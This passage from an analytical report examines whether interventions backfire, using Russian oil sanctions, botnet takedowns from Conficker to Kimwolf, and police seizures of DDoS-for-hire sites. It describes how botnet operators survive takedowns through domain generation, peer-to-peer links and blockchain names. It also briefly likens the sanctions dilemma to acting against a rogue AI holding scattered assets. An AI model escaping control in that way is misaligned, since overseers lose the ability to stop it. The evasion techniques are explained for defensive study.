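Russia had time to adapt, and some scholars of sanctions consider giving a target that time an avoidable mistake. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength at once, because slow pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and customers and lets its leaders rally the public against a foreign threat. As evidence, the book surveys about 200 sanctions episodes since the First World War and counts roughly a third as at least partly successful. The successes tended to be shorter than the failures. But governments lift sanctions when a target gives in and may leave failed ones in place for decades, so successes would probably be shorter however quickly the sanctions were imposed. The political scientist Robert Pape has also disputed most of the successes counted in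 an earlier edition.

Supporters of gradual pressure argue that it leaves room to bargain. A government that has already imposed every sanction it can has nothing more to threaten, and the target may conclude that it has little left to lose. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) provides some evidence for this, finding that economic threats often succeed before any sanctions begin. That finding supports making a credible threat first, but it does not show that many small steps work better than one large one after a threat has failed.

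Some sanctions on Russia took effect quickly, while others left time to adapt. Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves before Russia could move them. The EU agreed its ban on Russian crude in June 2022 but gave importers until December, and Russia used the interval to find ships and buyers. Almost three years passed between the first sanctions on Garantex and the seizure of its domain. The contrast suggests that acting quickly works better, although the reserves were also an easier target because they were already in Western hands.

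The oil measures came slowly mainly because governments feared a price shock and had to agree among themselves. Bargaining with Russia explains little of the delay. The EU spent nearly two months negotiating its July 2026 package and, under pressure from Greece, exempted ships carrying Russian gas to countries outside the EU. In April it had created a legal basis for banning all maritime services for Russian oil, but Hill Dickinson's *Sanctions* (2026) reports that the ban is on hold until the EU can coordinate it with the G7. Anyone acting against a rogue AI with scattered assets would face a similar choice between moving early with few partners and waiting for more.

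Delaying a ban would weaken it because the shadow fleet is growing. In June 2026 that fleet had no room for extra cargo, and tankers with Western links carried about 34% of Russia's crude exports, or 1.5 million barrels a day. A sudden ban would have stranded much of that oil until Russia found more ships. To offset the loss of all 1.5 million barrels, Russia would have needed a 52% higher price on the rest. That amount is about 1.5% of world supply, so even if each 1% cut in supply raised the price by 20%, losing it would have raised the price by only about 30%. The ban would probably have reduced Russia's revenue, but every oil importer would have paid higher prices during a shortage.

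## Botnet takedowns from Conficker to Kimwolf

Like the owners of Russia's shadow fleet, criminals who run botnets can replace what they lose. A botnet is a network of infected devices, from office computers to security cameras, controlled by a remote operator. The devices' owners usually don't know about the infection. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal from bank accounts or carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Police cannot visit every infected device, so most takedowns cut the operator's link to the devices but leave them infected.

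### How operators reach infected machines

In the simplest design, every infected device contacts a command server, a central machine that issues orders and receives reports (Saito and Stringhini 2015, *Master of Puppets*). If the malware contains only that server's numerical address, seizing the server ends the operator's control. Most operators use a domain name instead, because they can point it at a new server within minutes. Defenders then have to take over the name as well. They usually redirect it to a computer of their own, called a sinkhole, which gives the infected machines no orders and lets researchers count them.

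To avoid depending on a few domain names, some operators use a domain generation algorithm. Each day the malware calculates a new list of names, typically from the date. The operator runs the same calculation, registers one of the names and waits for the infected machines to find it. Defenders have to register or block every name on the list, every day, for as long as infected machines remain. If registering a name costs $10, registering a list of 250 costs defenders $2,500 a day, while the operator pays $10.

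A peer-to-peer botnet can run without central servers or domain names because the infected machines pass orders to one another. Defenders have to join the network and send the infected machines false contact lists until those machines connect only to sinkholes, which are servers the defenders control.

Many botnets combine these methods and hold one or more in reserve, so a takedown has to cover every channel. Closing nine channels out of ten achieves little if the tenth still reaches every machine, because the operator can use it to send new software and reopen the rest. The agency also has to act before its list of targets goes out of date. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a small botnet whose operators replace about five command servers a month. If investigators took three months to obtain warrants, the operators would have replaced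 about 15 servers by then.

Even a complete takedown leaves vulnerable devices that someone else can quickly infect. Hamminger's *The botnet that would not die* reports that Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras and routers whose code many later botnets reuse, doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours. At that pace, it would have needed less than nine hours to recover from losing 99% of its machines. Growth slows once the vulnerable devices are all infected, but rival operators then start competing for them.

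### Conficker

Conficker, a self-spreading program for Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines. Its first versions generated 250 domain names a day, and each infected machine tried them all. Researchers worked out how the names were generated and began registering them before its creators could. In February 2009 Microsoft, several security companies and ICANN, the body that coordinates the world's domain names, announced a joint effort that became known as the Conficker Working Group.

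A few weeks later, the botnet's authors released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, across more than 100 national and other domain endings. At $10 a name, registering them all would have cost $500,000 a day. The working group instead persuaded the registries for those endings to block or reserve the names in advance. In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues credit this coordination between governments, companies and internet bodies with preventing the botnet's authors from controlling it.

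The longer list also cost the authors something. Each machine now tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that slipped past the defenders would reach about 1% of the machines that day. If the authors managed to register k names, the share they reached would be about

1 − 0.99^k.

The botnet's operators would need 69 names to reach half the machines in a day. With one name a day for a month, they would reach about a quarter. Under the old system, one missed name would have let them reach the whole botnet, so the defenders now had far more names to block, but missing a few would do less damage.

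The new version also included peer-to-peer links, which blocking domain names did not close. In April 2009 Conficker's authors used these links to send some machines an update that installed spam software and a fake antivirus program, but they never used Conficker for anything on the scale many people had feared.

Registering the first 250 names probably did make the next intervention harder, because defenders then had to deal with more than 100 registries instead of a handful. But Conficker's developers were already revising the program and might have lengthened the list anyway. The intervention still worked, judged by the harm Conficker did. Many machines stayed infected and vulnerable to other criminals, but no one was sending them commands.

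### Kelihos

The first version of Kelihos sent about four billion spam messages a day. In September 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order to cut off the domain names the botnet used. Nadji and colleagues found that machines stopped reaching the listed names that day, and that the few related names the order had missed became inactive soon afterwards. The malware also had peer-to-peer links, which they suggest may have helped Kelihos return. Those links can't fully explain its return, because the security company Kaspersky had diverted them to a sinkhole as part of the same operation.

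A second version was spreading by early 2012. That March, Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and other researchers fed false contact lists to its machines and captured more than 100,000 of them in a sinkhole. Within a day, researchers found a nearly identical third version. The captured machines stayed in the sinkhole, so the operators had to rebuild with new infections.

The botnet recovered, but there is little sign that the takedown backfired. The operators lost many machines and had to pay or work to replace them, and their new software, a near-copy of the old, was no harder to attack. The takedown had affected most of the machines but not the people behind the botnet, the source code or the supply of new victims.

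A later attempt lasted. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested the botnet's Russian operator, Peter Levashov, at the United States' request, while the FBI redirected the infected machines to its own servers. The redirection resembled earlier attempts, so the arrest is probably why this one lasted.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. Its operators had planned for a takedown. Infected machines exchanged updates and lists of other infected machines directly, while a layer of relays carried stolen data to the operators' servers. If a machine lost its connection to the others, it tried domain names from a list of 1,000 generated each week.

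The operation against it, in late May and early June 2014, attacked these layers together. Researchers corrupted the contact lists on infected machines so that the machines connected to sinkholes. US authorities obtained court orders to take over the generated names, and American internet providers had to block those under Russia's registry. Police in several countries also seized servers, including those behind CryptoLocker, ransomware that the botnet had spread. Hamminger lists the FBI, Europol, Britain's National Crime Agency, two universities and five security companies among the participants. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him.

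About six weeks later, researchers found a variant built from the same code. Its developers had removed the peer-to-peer links and relied on generated domain names. One configuration produced 1,000 names a day and another 10,000, seven and 70 times the original rate. Blocking that many names would have taken more work, but without the peer-to-peer network the botnet had lost its best protection. Researchers who registered some of the names that summer counted infected addresses in the thousands or low tens of thousands, a small fraction of the old total.

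The original botnet did not recover. In July 2014 the US Justice Department reported that nearly all of the botnet's active machines were contacting only the government's substitute server, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31% since the operation. An arrest is not always necessary for a lasting result. Bogachev was still free, so this one must have come mostly from closing all the channels at once, and perhaps from the fear of prosecution.

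### Rapper Bot, Aisuru and Kimwolf

The most recent case for backfire began in August 2025, when US authorities charged an Oregon man with operating Rapper Bot, a botnet rented out for DDoS attacks, and took control of it. Over the next few months a rival botnet, Aisuru, and its offshoot Kimwolf grew to record size. In CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, says the seizure and arrest paved the way for both. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) also describes Aisuru expanding to fill the gap.

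The table shows the sequence, with attack sizes in terabits per second (Tbps). Slashdot's *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs In Record DDoS* (2025) quotes the attack sizes from the journalist Brian Krebs. Paganini's *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* (2026) reports Lumen's machine counts for September and October. The December estimate comes from XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*.

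| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Aisuru attacks reach 6.35 Tbps and, days later, more than 11 Tbps |
| August 2025 | US authorities take over Rapper Bot |
| September 2025 | Aisuru's daily active machines rise from 50,000 to 200,000, and its attacks pass 22 Tbps |
| 6 October 2025 | An Aisuru attack reaches 29.6 Tbps |
| Mid-October 2025 | Kimwolf has about 800,000 machines |
| December 2025 | Kimwolf probably has more than 1.8 million devices |

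#### Whether the seizure caused the growth

The analysts' explanation is plausible because botnets of this kind compete. They target the same poorly protected devices, and some, including FlyLegit, shut down rival software on the machines they infect. NETSCOUT, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, warns that successor botnets often take over the same devices after a disruption. Such a takeover would be competitive release, as in the malaria experiments.

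But Aisuru was already growing fast and had set attack records three months before the seizure. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, count 1,304 very large Aisuru attacks between July and September, 54% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about 850 between April and June, when Rapper Bot was still running.

Rapper Bot also left behind too few machines to explain all of Aisuru's growth. US prosecutors estimated that Rapper Bot had between 65,000 and 95,000 machines. If Aisuru had captured every one of them, they would account for at most about 63% of the 150,000 machines it added in September. The true share was presumably lower, since the operators of other botnets wanted them too.

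Rapper Bot's machines could account for less than 5% of Kimwolf's eventual size. Kimwolf's operators found most of their victims elsewhere, by exploiting residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through devices in ordinary homes. This let them infect cheap Android TV boxes that home routers normally shield from the internet. Formosa himself called these devices an "untapped population" that no other botnet had been able to reach. Lumen also found nearly all the machines from one early surge for sale on a single proxy service, according to The Hacker News (2026).

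The seizure may also have helped indirectly. Rapper Bot's customers needed another supplier, and their money could have paid for Kimwolf, which some of the same criminals ran. No one has measured this. The seizure most likely sped up Aisuru's growth in September and had little to do with the much larger growth that followed.

The figures are rough. Krebs put Aisuru at about 300,000 machines in October 2025, while Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated one to four million. One reason is that home internet addresses change. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that 74% of attacking addresses were active for two days or less, so a count of addresses over several weeks can greatly exaggerate the number of devices.

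#### Disruption and disclosure

Lumen began cutting off the botnets' command servers in autumn 2025 by discarding any traffic to or from them that crossed its network. It blocked more than 550 servers in four months, but Paganini reports that the operators restored service within hours. Formosa's colleagues still considered the effort worthwhile because it kept the operators busy and limited the botnet's strength.

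Takedowns disrupted Kimwolf's domain names twice in December 2025. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version with several ways to survive takedowns. The new version looked up its command servers through the Ethereum Name Service, a blockchain naming system in which no registrar can suspend a name. If that failed, it tried a hidden address on the anonymity network Tor. Unit 42 describes the design as a direct response to the December takedowns, although earlier versions had already begun to use blockchain names.

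On this evidence, the December action made the next one harder. The operators still needed physical or rented servers behind those names, and police could seize those servers. But police could no longer stop the operators from pointing the same name at a new server the next day.

Defenders may also have helped Kimwolf's rivals. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread so quickly. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices. Without the disclosure, though, proxy companies and device owners could not have closed a gap they did not know about, and rival criminals might still have worked out the method by studying Kimwolf's software. It is unknown whether the disclosure led to more infections overall.

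#### The March 2026 operation and its aftermath

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026) reports that investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. About two dozen companies helped, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and Lumen. Acting against all four competitors at once was a sensible precaution, because none of them could easily take over the others' machines. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old whom they suspect of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

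Other botnets remained, though. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes a new Mirai variant competing for devices at nearly the same time as the operation. Later in the year, researchers found two more, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

The best public record of what followed comes from Cloudflare, an internet company that blocks attacks on its customers. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) gives the quarterly totals.

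| Quarter of 2026 | Network-layer attacks | Attacks above 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April to June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July to September | 18.2 million | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its third-quarter report that the fall in the largest attacks was "possibly" a result of the March operation. But the operation took place 12 days before the end of the first quarter, so its effect should have been clearest in the second quarter, when attacks above 1 Tbps rose sixfold.

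The arrest in May fits the timing better. So does a change in technique that Cloudflare (2026) describes in its report on the first half of the year. In the second quarter attackers moved towards reflection, in which they send small requests to public servers under the victim's forged address so that the much larger replies go to the victim. One reflection method, CLDAP, grew by 580% that quarter and almost disappeared in the next. Reflection needs fewer infected devices, so attackers who had lost access to the big botnets might well have turned to it. If it produced many of the largest attacks, it could explain both the rise and the fall, but Cloudflare does not report how many it produced.

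The growing total is poor evidence of backfire, because attacks were multiplying long before March. Cloudflare's count of network-layer attacks rose by 87% in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the attacks in 2026 were also small and brief, and Cloudflare considers them typical of DDoS-for-hire services, websites that sell attacks to anyone.

Other companies saw different trends. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, roughly the opposite of Cloudflare's third-quarter findings. StormWall, which sells DDoS protection in Russia, saw no improvement there after the March operation, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). Each company sees only the attacks on its own customers and has a product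 to sell, so none of these reports can show whether the operation reduced the harm.

### Measuring how much a takedown reached

Nadji and colleagues tried to measure coverage more directly with a system called rza, which starts from the domain names listed in a takedown's court order and searches for others the same botnet was using. It uses a database of the internet addresses each name pointed to in the past. If an unlisted name shared an address with a listed one in the week before the takedown, it may also belong to the botnet. The system then marks the names that known malware had contacted and those with a poor reputation.

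It also looks for fallback channels by running the malware in a laboratory. In one test the researchers pretend that its domain names no longer exist, and in another they break its connections to servers. They run each test twice, the second time for twice as long. If the malware tries the same contacts as usual, it has no fallback. If it tries a few more, it has a fixed reserve list. If it keeps finding new ones as the test goes on, it is generating names or using peer-to-peer links. These rules correctly classified 97% of 595 samples whose behaviour was already known.

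For each takedown, they calculated a ratio:

typical daily lookups of the names rza found ÷ typical daily lookups of the names the takedown targeted.

A ratio well above one suggests that the takedown missed names that many infected machines were using. The researchers applied this measure to the first Kelihos takedown and two others led by Microsoft. One targeted an earlier group of Zeus botnets, unrelated to the 2014 operation. The other targeted 3322.org, a Chinese service that provided web addresses to many customers, including the operators of the Nitol botnet.

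| Takedown | Ratio for names contacted by known malware | Ratio for names with a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The 3322.org takedown clearly fell short, reaching only about 7% of the suspicious traffic by the stricter measure. Microsoft had also taken over the system that answered lookups for the whole service, so lookups for the malicious domain names it missed became faster and more reliable. Whether the Kelihos and Zeus takedowns fell short depends on how far one trusts a domain name's reputation, because names with a poor reputation may belong to other criminals who happened to rent space on the same servers.

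Lookups are an imperfect measure of how many machines are infected, and three takedowns are too few to estimate a general failure rate. Kelihos also shows the measure's limits, because the botnet returned even though its domain names went dead as planned.

The researchers then examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that taking over domain names alone could probably disable 42 of them. Of these, 25 had no fallback and 17 had a fixed reserve list that defenders could find in advance. The other three botnets used generated names or peer-to-peer links. The result is surprisingly hopeful, since it means most operators had not prepared for a well-researched takedown. But it is old, and Kimwolf's blockchain names would not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Nadji, Perdisci and Antonakakis returned to the subject in *Still Beheading Hydras* (2017).

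They mainly recommend mapping every control channel before disrupting any. If the malware has a reserve list of domain names, investigators should add those names to the target list and test again until nothing new appears. If it generates domain names, they need to work out the algorithm and get the registries' cooperation first. If it has peer-to-peer links, they need a way to disrupt those too.

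Broader takedowns can also harm more bystanders. In the Zeus case, targeting every domain that shared an address with the botnet would have caught 98% of the domains the researchers considered malicious. But only 3% of the targeted domains would have been malicious by that standard, and the rest could have included legitimate websites. The researchers therefore reserve this "nuclear" option for botnets dangerous enough to justify it.

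They also found that defenders interfered with each other's work. Microsoft's Zeus takedown seized domain names that another organisation was already using to monitor infected machines. They propose a quick arbitration procedure modelled on the one for trademark disputes over domain names, which handled more than 2,500 cases in its first year. The new procedure would be cheaper than going to court and would give security companies a place to coordinate.

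### Takedowns that lasted

USENIX's *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014), the announcement of a discussion led by Antonakakis, says that only a handful of botnet takedowns could be objectively judged successful. The takedowns that lasted tended to deprive the operator of every way to regain control of the infected machines, or of something hard to replace.

In the 2011 operation against the Coreflood botnet, the FBI replaced the botnet's command servers with its own, which sent the malware on victims' computers a command to stop running, as eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* describes. A month earlier, US Marshals had entered five hosting companies in seven American cities and seized the servers of Rustock, a botnet that at one point sent nearly half of the world's spam, while Microsoft blocked the addresses that controlled it. Rustock never recovered, partly because so many of its servers were in one country,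 within reach of a single legal system.

DNSChanger was vulnerable for a different reason. It had changed the settings of at least 300,000 computers so that they looked up websites through the criminals' own servers, which let the criminals send people to pages full of paid advertisements. The scheme could not work without those servers, and police physically seized them in late 2011. Switching them off would have cut the victims off from most of the internet, so the authorities had replacements running for several months while people repaired their computers.

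By contrast, cutting off McColo, a hosting company popular with spammers, reduced the world's spam by as much as two-thirds in 2008, but only until the botnets' operators found other hosts. In 2010 Dutch police seized 143 of the Bredolab botnet's command servers and arrested the man accused of running it, yet researchers kept finding new samples of the malware. Mariposa's operators recovered some of their domain names by bribing a registrar, a company that sells and manages such names, so even a takedown that covered every technical target could be undermined by the people who controlled those targets.

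## Police seizures of DDoS-for-hire websites

Booters, or stressers, are websites where people with no technical skill can buy denial-of-service attacks, the floods of traffic described in the previous section. Customers enter a target's internet address, choose the type and length of attack, and pay.

Booter prices start at about €10, according to ASIS International. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Some booters send their traffic from botnets, but many bounce it off public servers by reflection, described in the previous section. Booter operators need strangers to find their websites, so the police can find them too, and researchers can track both the sellers and the attacks.

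### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 US authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first wave.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results of the seizures. Some of them had helped the police choose targets by testing and ranking booters each week, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in the outcome. The researchers hosted the police notice shown to anyone who tried to visit a seized site, so they could log the visits. The web-analytics company Similarweb supplied estimates of traffic before the seizures and to the sites that returned.

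The researchers used four sources to count attacks. Two were networks of honeypots, decoy servers that record the intended victim when attackers try to use them for reflection. The third was a set of alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the fourth was the running totals of attacks that most booters publish to impress buyers. The researchers also read 1,704 posts on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, and collected more than 34,000 messages from booters' Telegram channels.

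| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new name to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of seized names registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |

Most operators who returned chose nearly the same domain name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. Some gave customers extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

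Every booter seized in the second wave came back, but nine of the 11 had already done so once. The first wave had removed the operators who were readiest to give up, so the second mostly hit the stubborn ones, the same selection effect as in the model of easy and hard hosts. Operators took longer overall to return than in the first wave, although they reopened faster once they had a new name. Fewer of them relied on American companies that must obey a US court, which would make a third seizure harder. Eleven booters are too few for a reliable statistical test of these changes.

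Customers returned more slowly than the websites did. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but two weeks after the first wave their replacements received about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, although the rounded visit counts imply slightly less. The earlier total also includes visits to the 23 booters that never reopened, so the average returning site probably lost a smaller share. Three-quarters of the internet addresses in the police logs were used to visit only one seized site, which suggests that many customers did not know where else to go.

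Visits to the sites that had survived the first wave of seizures fell by 70% after the second, but recovered within two weeks. The remaining customers were probably more committed by then.

### The effect on the number of attacks

Attack numbers vary with the season and were changing anyway, so Vu and colleagues fitted a statistical model, a negative binomial regression. It predicts the number of attacks in each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then multiplies the prediction by e^b in the weeks after a seizure. The estimated percentage change is therefore

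100 × (e^b − 1),

where b is the coefficient that best fits the data. For the honeypot network called Hopscotch, b was −0.499 after the first wave, which puts attacks 39% below the expected level. The table converts the published coefficients in this way. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | First wave | Second wave | Christmas 2021 (no seizures) |
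|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

UDP and TCP are two basic methods of sending data over the internet, and booters are best known for UDP attacks. The first wave of seizures had a significant effect on UDP attacks but not on TCP attacks, which is some evidence that the seizures caused the fall in attacks. The researchers summarise the overall fall as 20–40%, but the estimates vary more widely than that.

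Nobody seized any booters around Christmas 2021, yet Hopscotch recorded almost as large a drop in attacks then as a year later, and NETSCOUT's UDP count fell slightly more than it did a year later. Only AmpPot's data show a clear difference between the two winters. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably contributed to the later drop, because all four sources fell at once and NETSCOUT's UDP count reached its lowest level of the two years. They treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

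In every source, the drop lasted at most about six weeks. Hopscotch then recorded more attacks than before the seizures.

The second wave had no significant effect in any source. The honeypot data are too noisy to estimate the effect precisely, since the 95% confidence interval for Hopscotch runs from a 27% fall to a 121% rise. The other sources have narrower ranges, from a 10% fall to a 17% rise in NETSCOUT's UDP figures and within 9% either way in the booters' own totals.

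The market recovered quickly partly because the seizures covered less of it than the number of seized websites suggests. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. They did not grow unusually fast afterwards, and small new booters replaced most of the lost volume. The seizures also disrupted a wholesale trade in which large booters sell attack capacity to smaller ones. Automated orders to the seized sites fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week, but some customers' software kept placing orders for months, apparently because nobody had noticed that the attacks had stopped.

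### The 2018 seizures

An earlier and much smaller operation seems to have had a longer effect. On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 domain names and arrested three operators, which closed seven working booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used Hopscotch data and the same kind of model, and found attacks 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. The operation closed two of the three largest booters, whereas the two largest survived the 2022 operation. This may explain why the earlier effect lasted longer, though two operations are weak evidence.

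*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation using traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Traffic to the servers that attackers use for reflection fell immediately, but there was no significant change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. Collier and colleagues suggest that the study covered too few months to allow for seasonal changes. Police time these operations for December because they expect more attacks during the school holidays, yet attacks often decline around Christmas. Analysts who assume that attacks would otherwise have risen will therefore estimate a larger effect from the seizures than those who assume a decline.

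The 2018 operation also concentrated the market in the one large booter that the FBI left alone, which ended up with about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Resistant parasites multiply in a similar way when a drug kills their competitors. Collier and colleagues see an advantage in this concentration, because a market that depends on one supplier is easier to disrupt next time. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

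From then on, the attack totals that booters reported kept rising, while the honeypots recorded little growth. The researchers attribute the difference to a move from reflection attacks to botnets, whose traffic the honeypots cannot detect. Anyone relying on honeypots alone might have wrongly concluded that the seizures were a lasting success.

An operation earlier in 2018 came closer to backfiring. In April, police seized the domain of Webstresser, then probably the most popular booter, and arrested its alleged administrators in several countries. Worldwide attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% for four weeks, which the researchers presume was revenge. If they are right, the operation backfired for Dutch victims. The world as a whole was still better off, because the Netherlands normally received only 2% or 3% of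 all attacks.

### Acting on customers' trust

Police have also tried to discourage buyers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google advertisements that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Gaming services tend to match players within the same country, so attackers often live in the same country as their victims. An advertising campaign limited to Britain should therefore have affected attacks on British addresses. The United States, where the advertisements did not appear, offers a rough baseline. Collier and colleagues fitted a straight line to each country's attack numbers. Britain's slope fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. If Britain's slope would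 otherwise have risen by as much as America's, the campaign lowered it by about 4.8, enough to stop the growth.

The effect hardly outlasted the advertisements. British attack numbers stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again. The evidence is also a single comparison between two countries. A British court had sentenced a man involved in another booter, vDOS, days before the campaign began, but the effect of that sentence seems to have faded within three weeks, so it can't easily explain half a year without growth.

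*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven later campaigns by European police forces. Vu and colleagues describe the effects as mixed and short-term, so the British result may have been unusually good.

#### Why trust may be harder to replace than a server

A booter operator can buy a new domain name for a few dollars and move the website to it within hours. Winning back customers takes longer, because they have to find the new site and decide whether to trust it, since it might belong to a swindler or the police rather than the old operator. Customers who have lost a prepaid subscription also can't ask a court for a refund.

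The NCA deliberately added to this doubt by setting up fake booters around the time of the first wave. People who tried to register saw a warning that they were breaking the law. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but most of the interest disappeared within about a week of its peak. The NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023, and users of Hack Forums warned each other about the traps.

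Customers had reason to distrust booters even before the police got involved. Kopp and colleagues paid one booter $178.84 for a premium service that promised attacks of 80 to 100 gigabits per second. When they tested it on their own equipment, the strongest attack reached about 20 gigabits per second.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, interviewed booter operators and police officers to find out why the British campaign might have worked. Most customers are young, buy only a few attacks and soon lose interest, so the market needs a steady supply of newcomers. The campaign's advertisements reach newcomers when they first search for a booter, before they have an account or a favourite supplier. The advertisements also contradict many newcomers' reassuring belief that buying attacks is legal or that the police don't care.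 Existing customers have less reason to search, which may explain why the campaign stopped growth but did not reduce attacks.

Seizures can also lead operators to quit. FBI agents told the researchers that in 2018 they were mainly trying to pressure the people who ran the services, since the equipment was easy to replace. Running a booter's servers is tedious work that few people in the market can do, and several of those who did it quit after the seizures. One said the risk was no longer worth it.

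Payment is another part of the business that is hard to replace. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The others could have bought Bitcoin, but the extra effort was apparently enough to put them off a cheap, impulsive purchase.

The first wave of seizures in 2022 damaged the reputation of individual websites, and weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months. But attack numbers recovered while visits to the old sites stayed low, probably because demand persisted and new suppliers met it. Unlike a seizure, which gives customers a reason to distrust one booter, a warning about the law applies to all of them. On Hack Forums, posts claiming that booters are legal have become much rarer over the past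 five years, and fear of arrest has grown. The researchers cannot say how much of that change any single police action caused.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Police forces now carry out most of these actions under an international campaign called Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 customers for further action. CIBERIA's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation* describes a later action coordinated from Poland, which led to four arrests and the seizure of nine domains.

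The police have also focused more on customers. Between April and August 2024, the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost disappeared from search engines. During an action week involving 21 countries in April 2026, police took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings by email and letter, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the police also obtained databases of more than three million user accounts. The warnings went to about 2.5% of the accounts, although some people presumably had several and others had stopped using theirs.

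US authorities seized a domain belonging to the booter NightmareStresser in 2022, but the service continued under another name. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that it had more than 550,000 users by the time the authorities seized it again in September 2026. Court documents mention hundreds of attacks since 2022, while *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands.

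The effect of these later actions is much less clear than that of the first two waves, because Vu and colleagues' attack records end in June 2023. Cloudflare's attack counts, given in the previous section, kept rising after the April action, so the action evidently did not cause a large and lasting fall in attacks on the company's customers. Since attacks were already rising quickly, the counts don't show that the action made matters worse either.

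### Recovery or backfire

The number of attacks recovered after the 2022 seizures, but the seizures did not backfire by this measure. If they caused the whole drop that Hopscotch recorded, they prevented about 39% of attacks for six weeks, or roughly 2.3 weeks' worth of attacks at the expected level. If they caused a drop of only 13%, the lowest significant estimate, they prevented about 0.8 weeks' worth. Attacks would have had to run 10% above their expected level for another 23 weeks to cancel the larger reduction.

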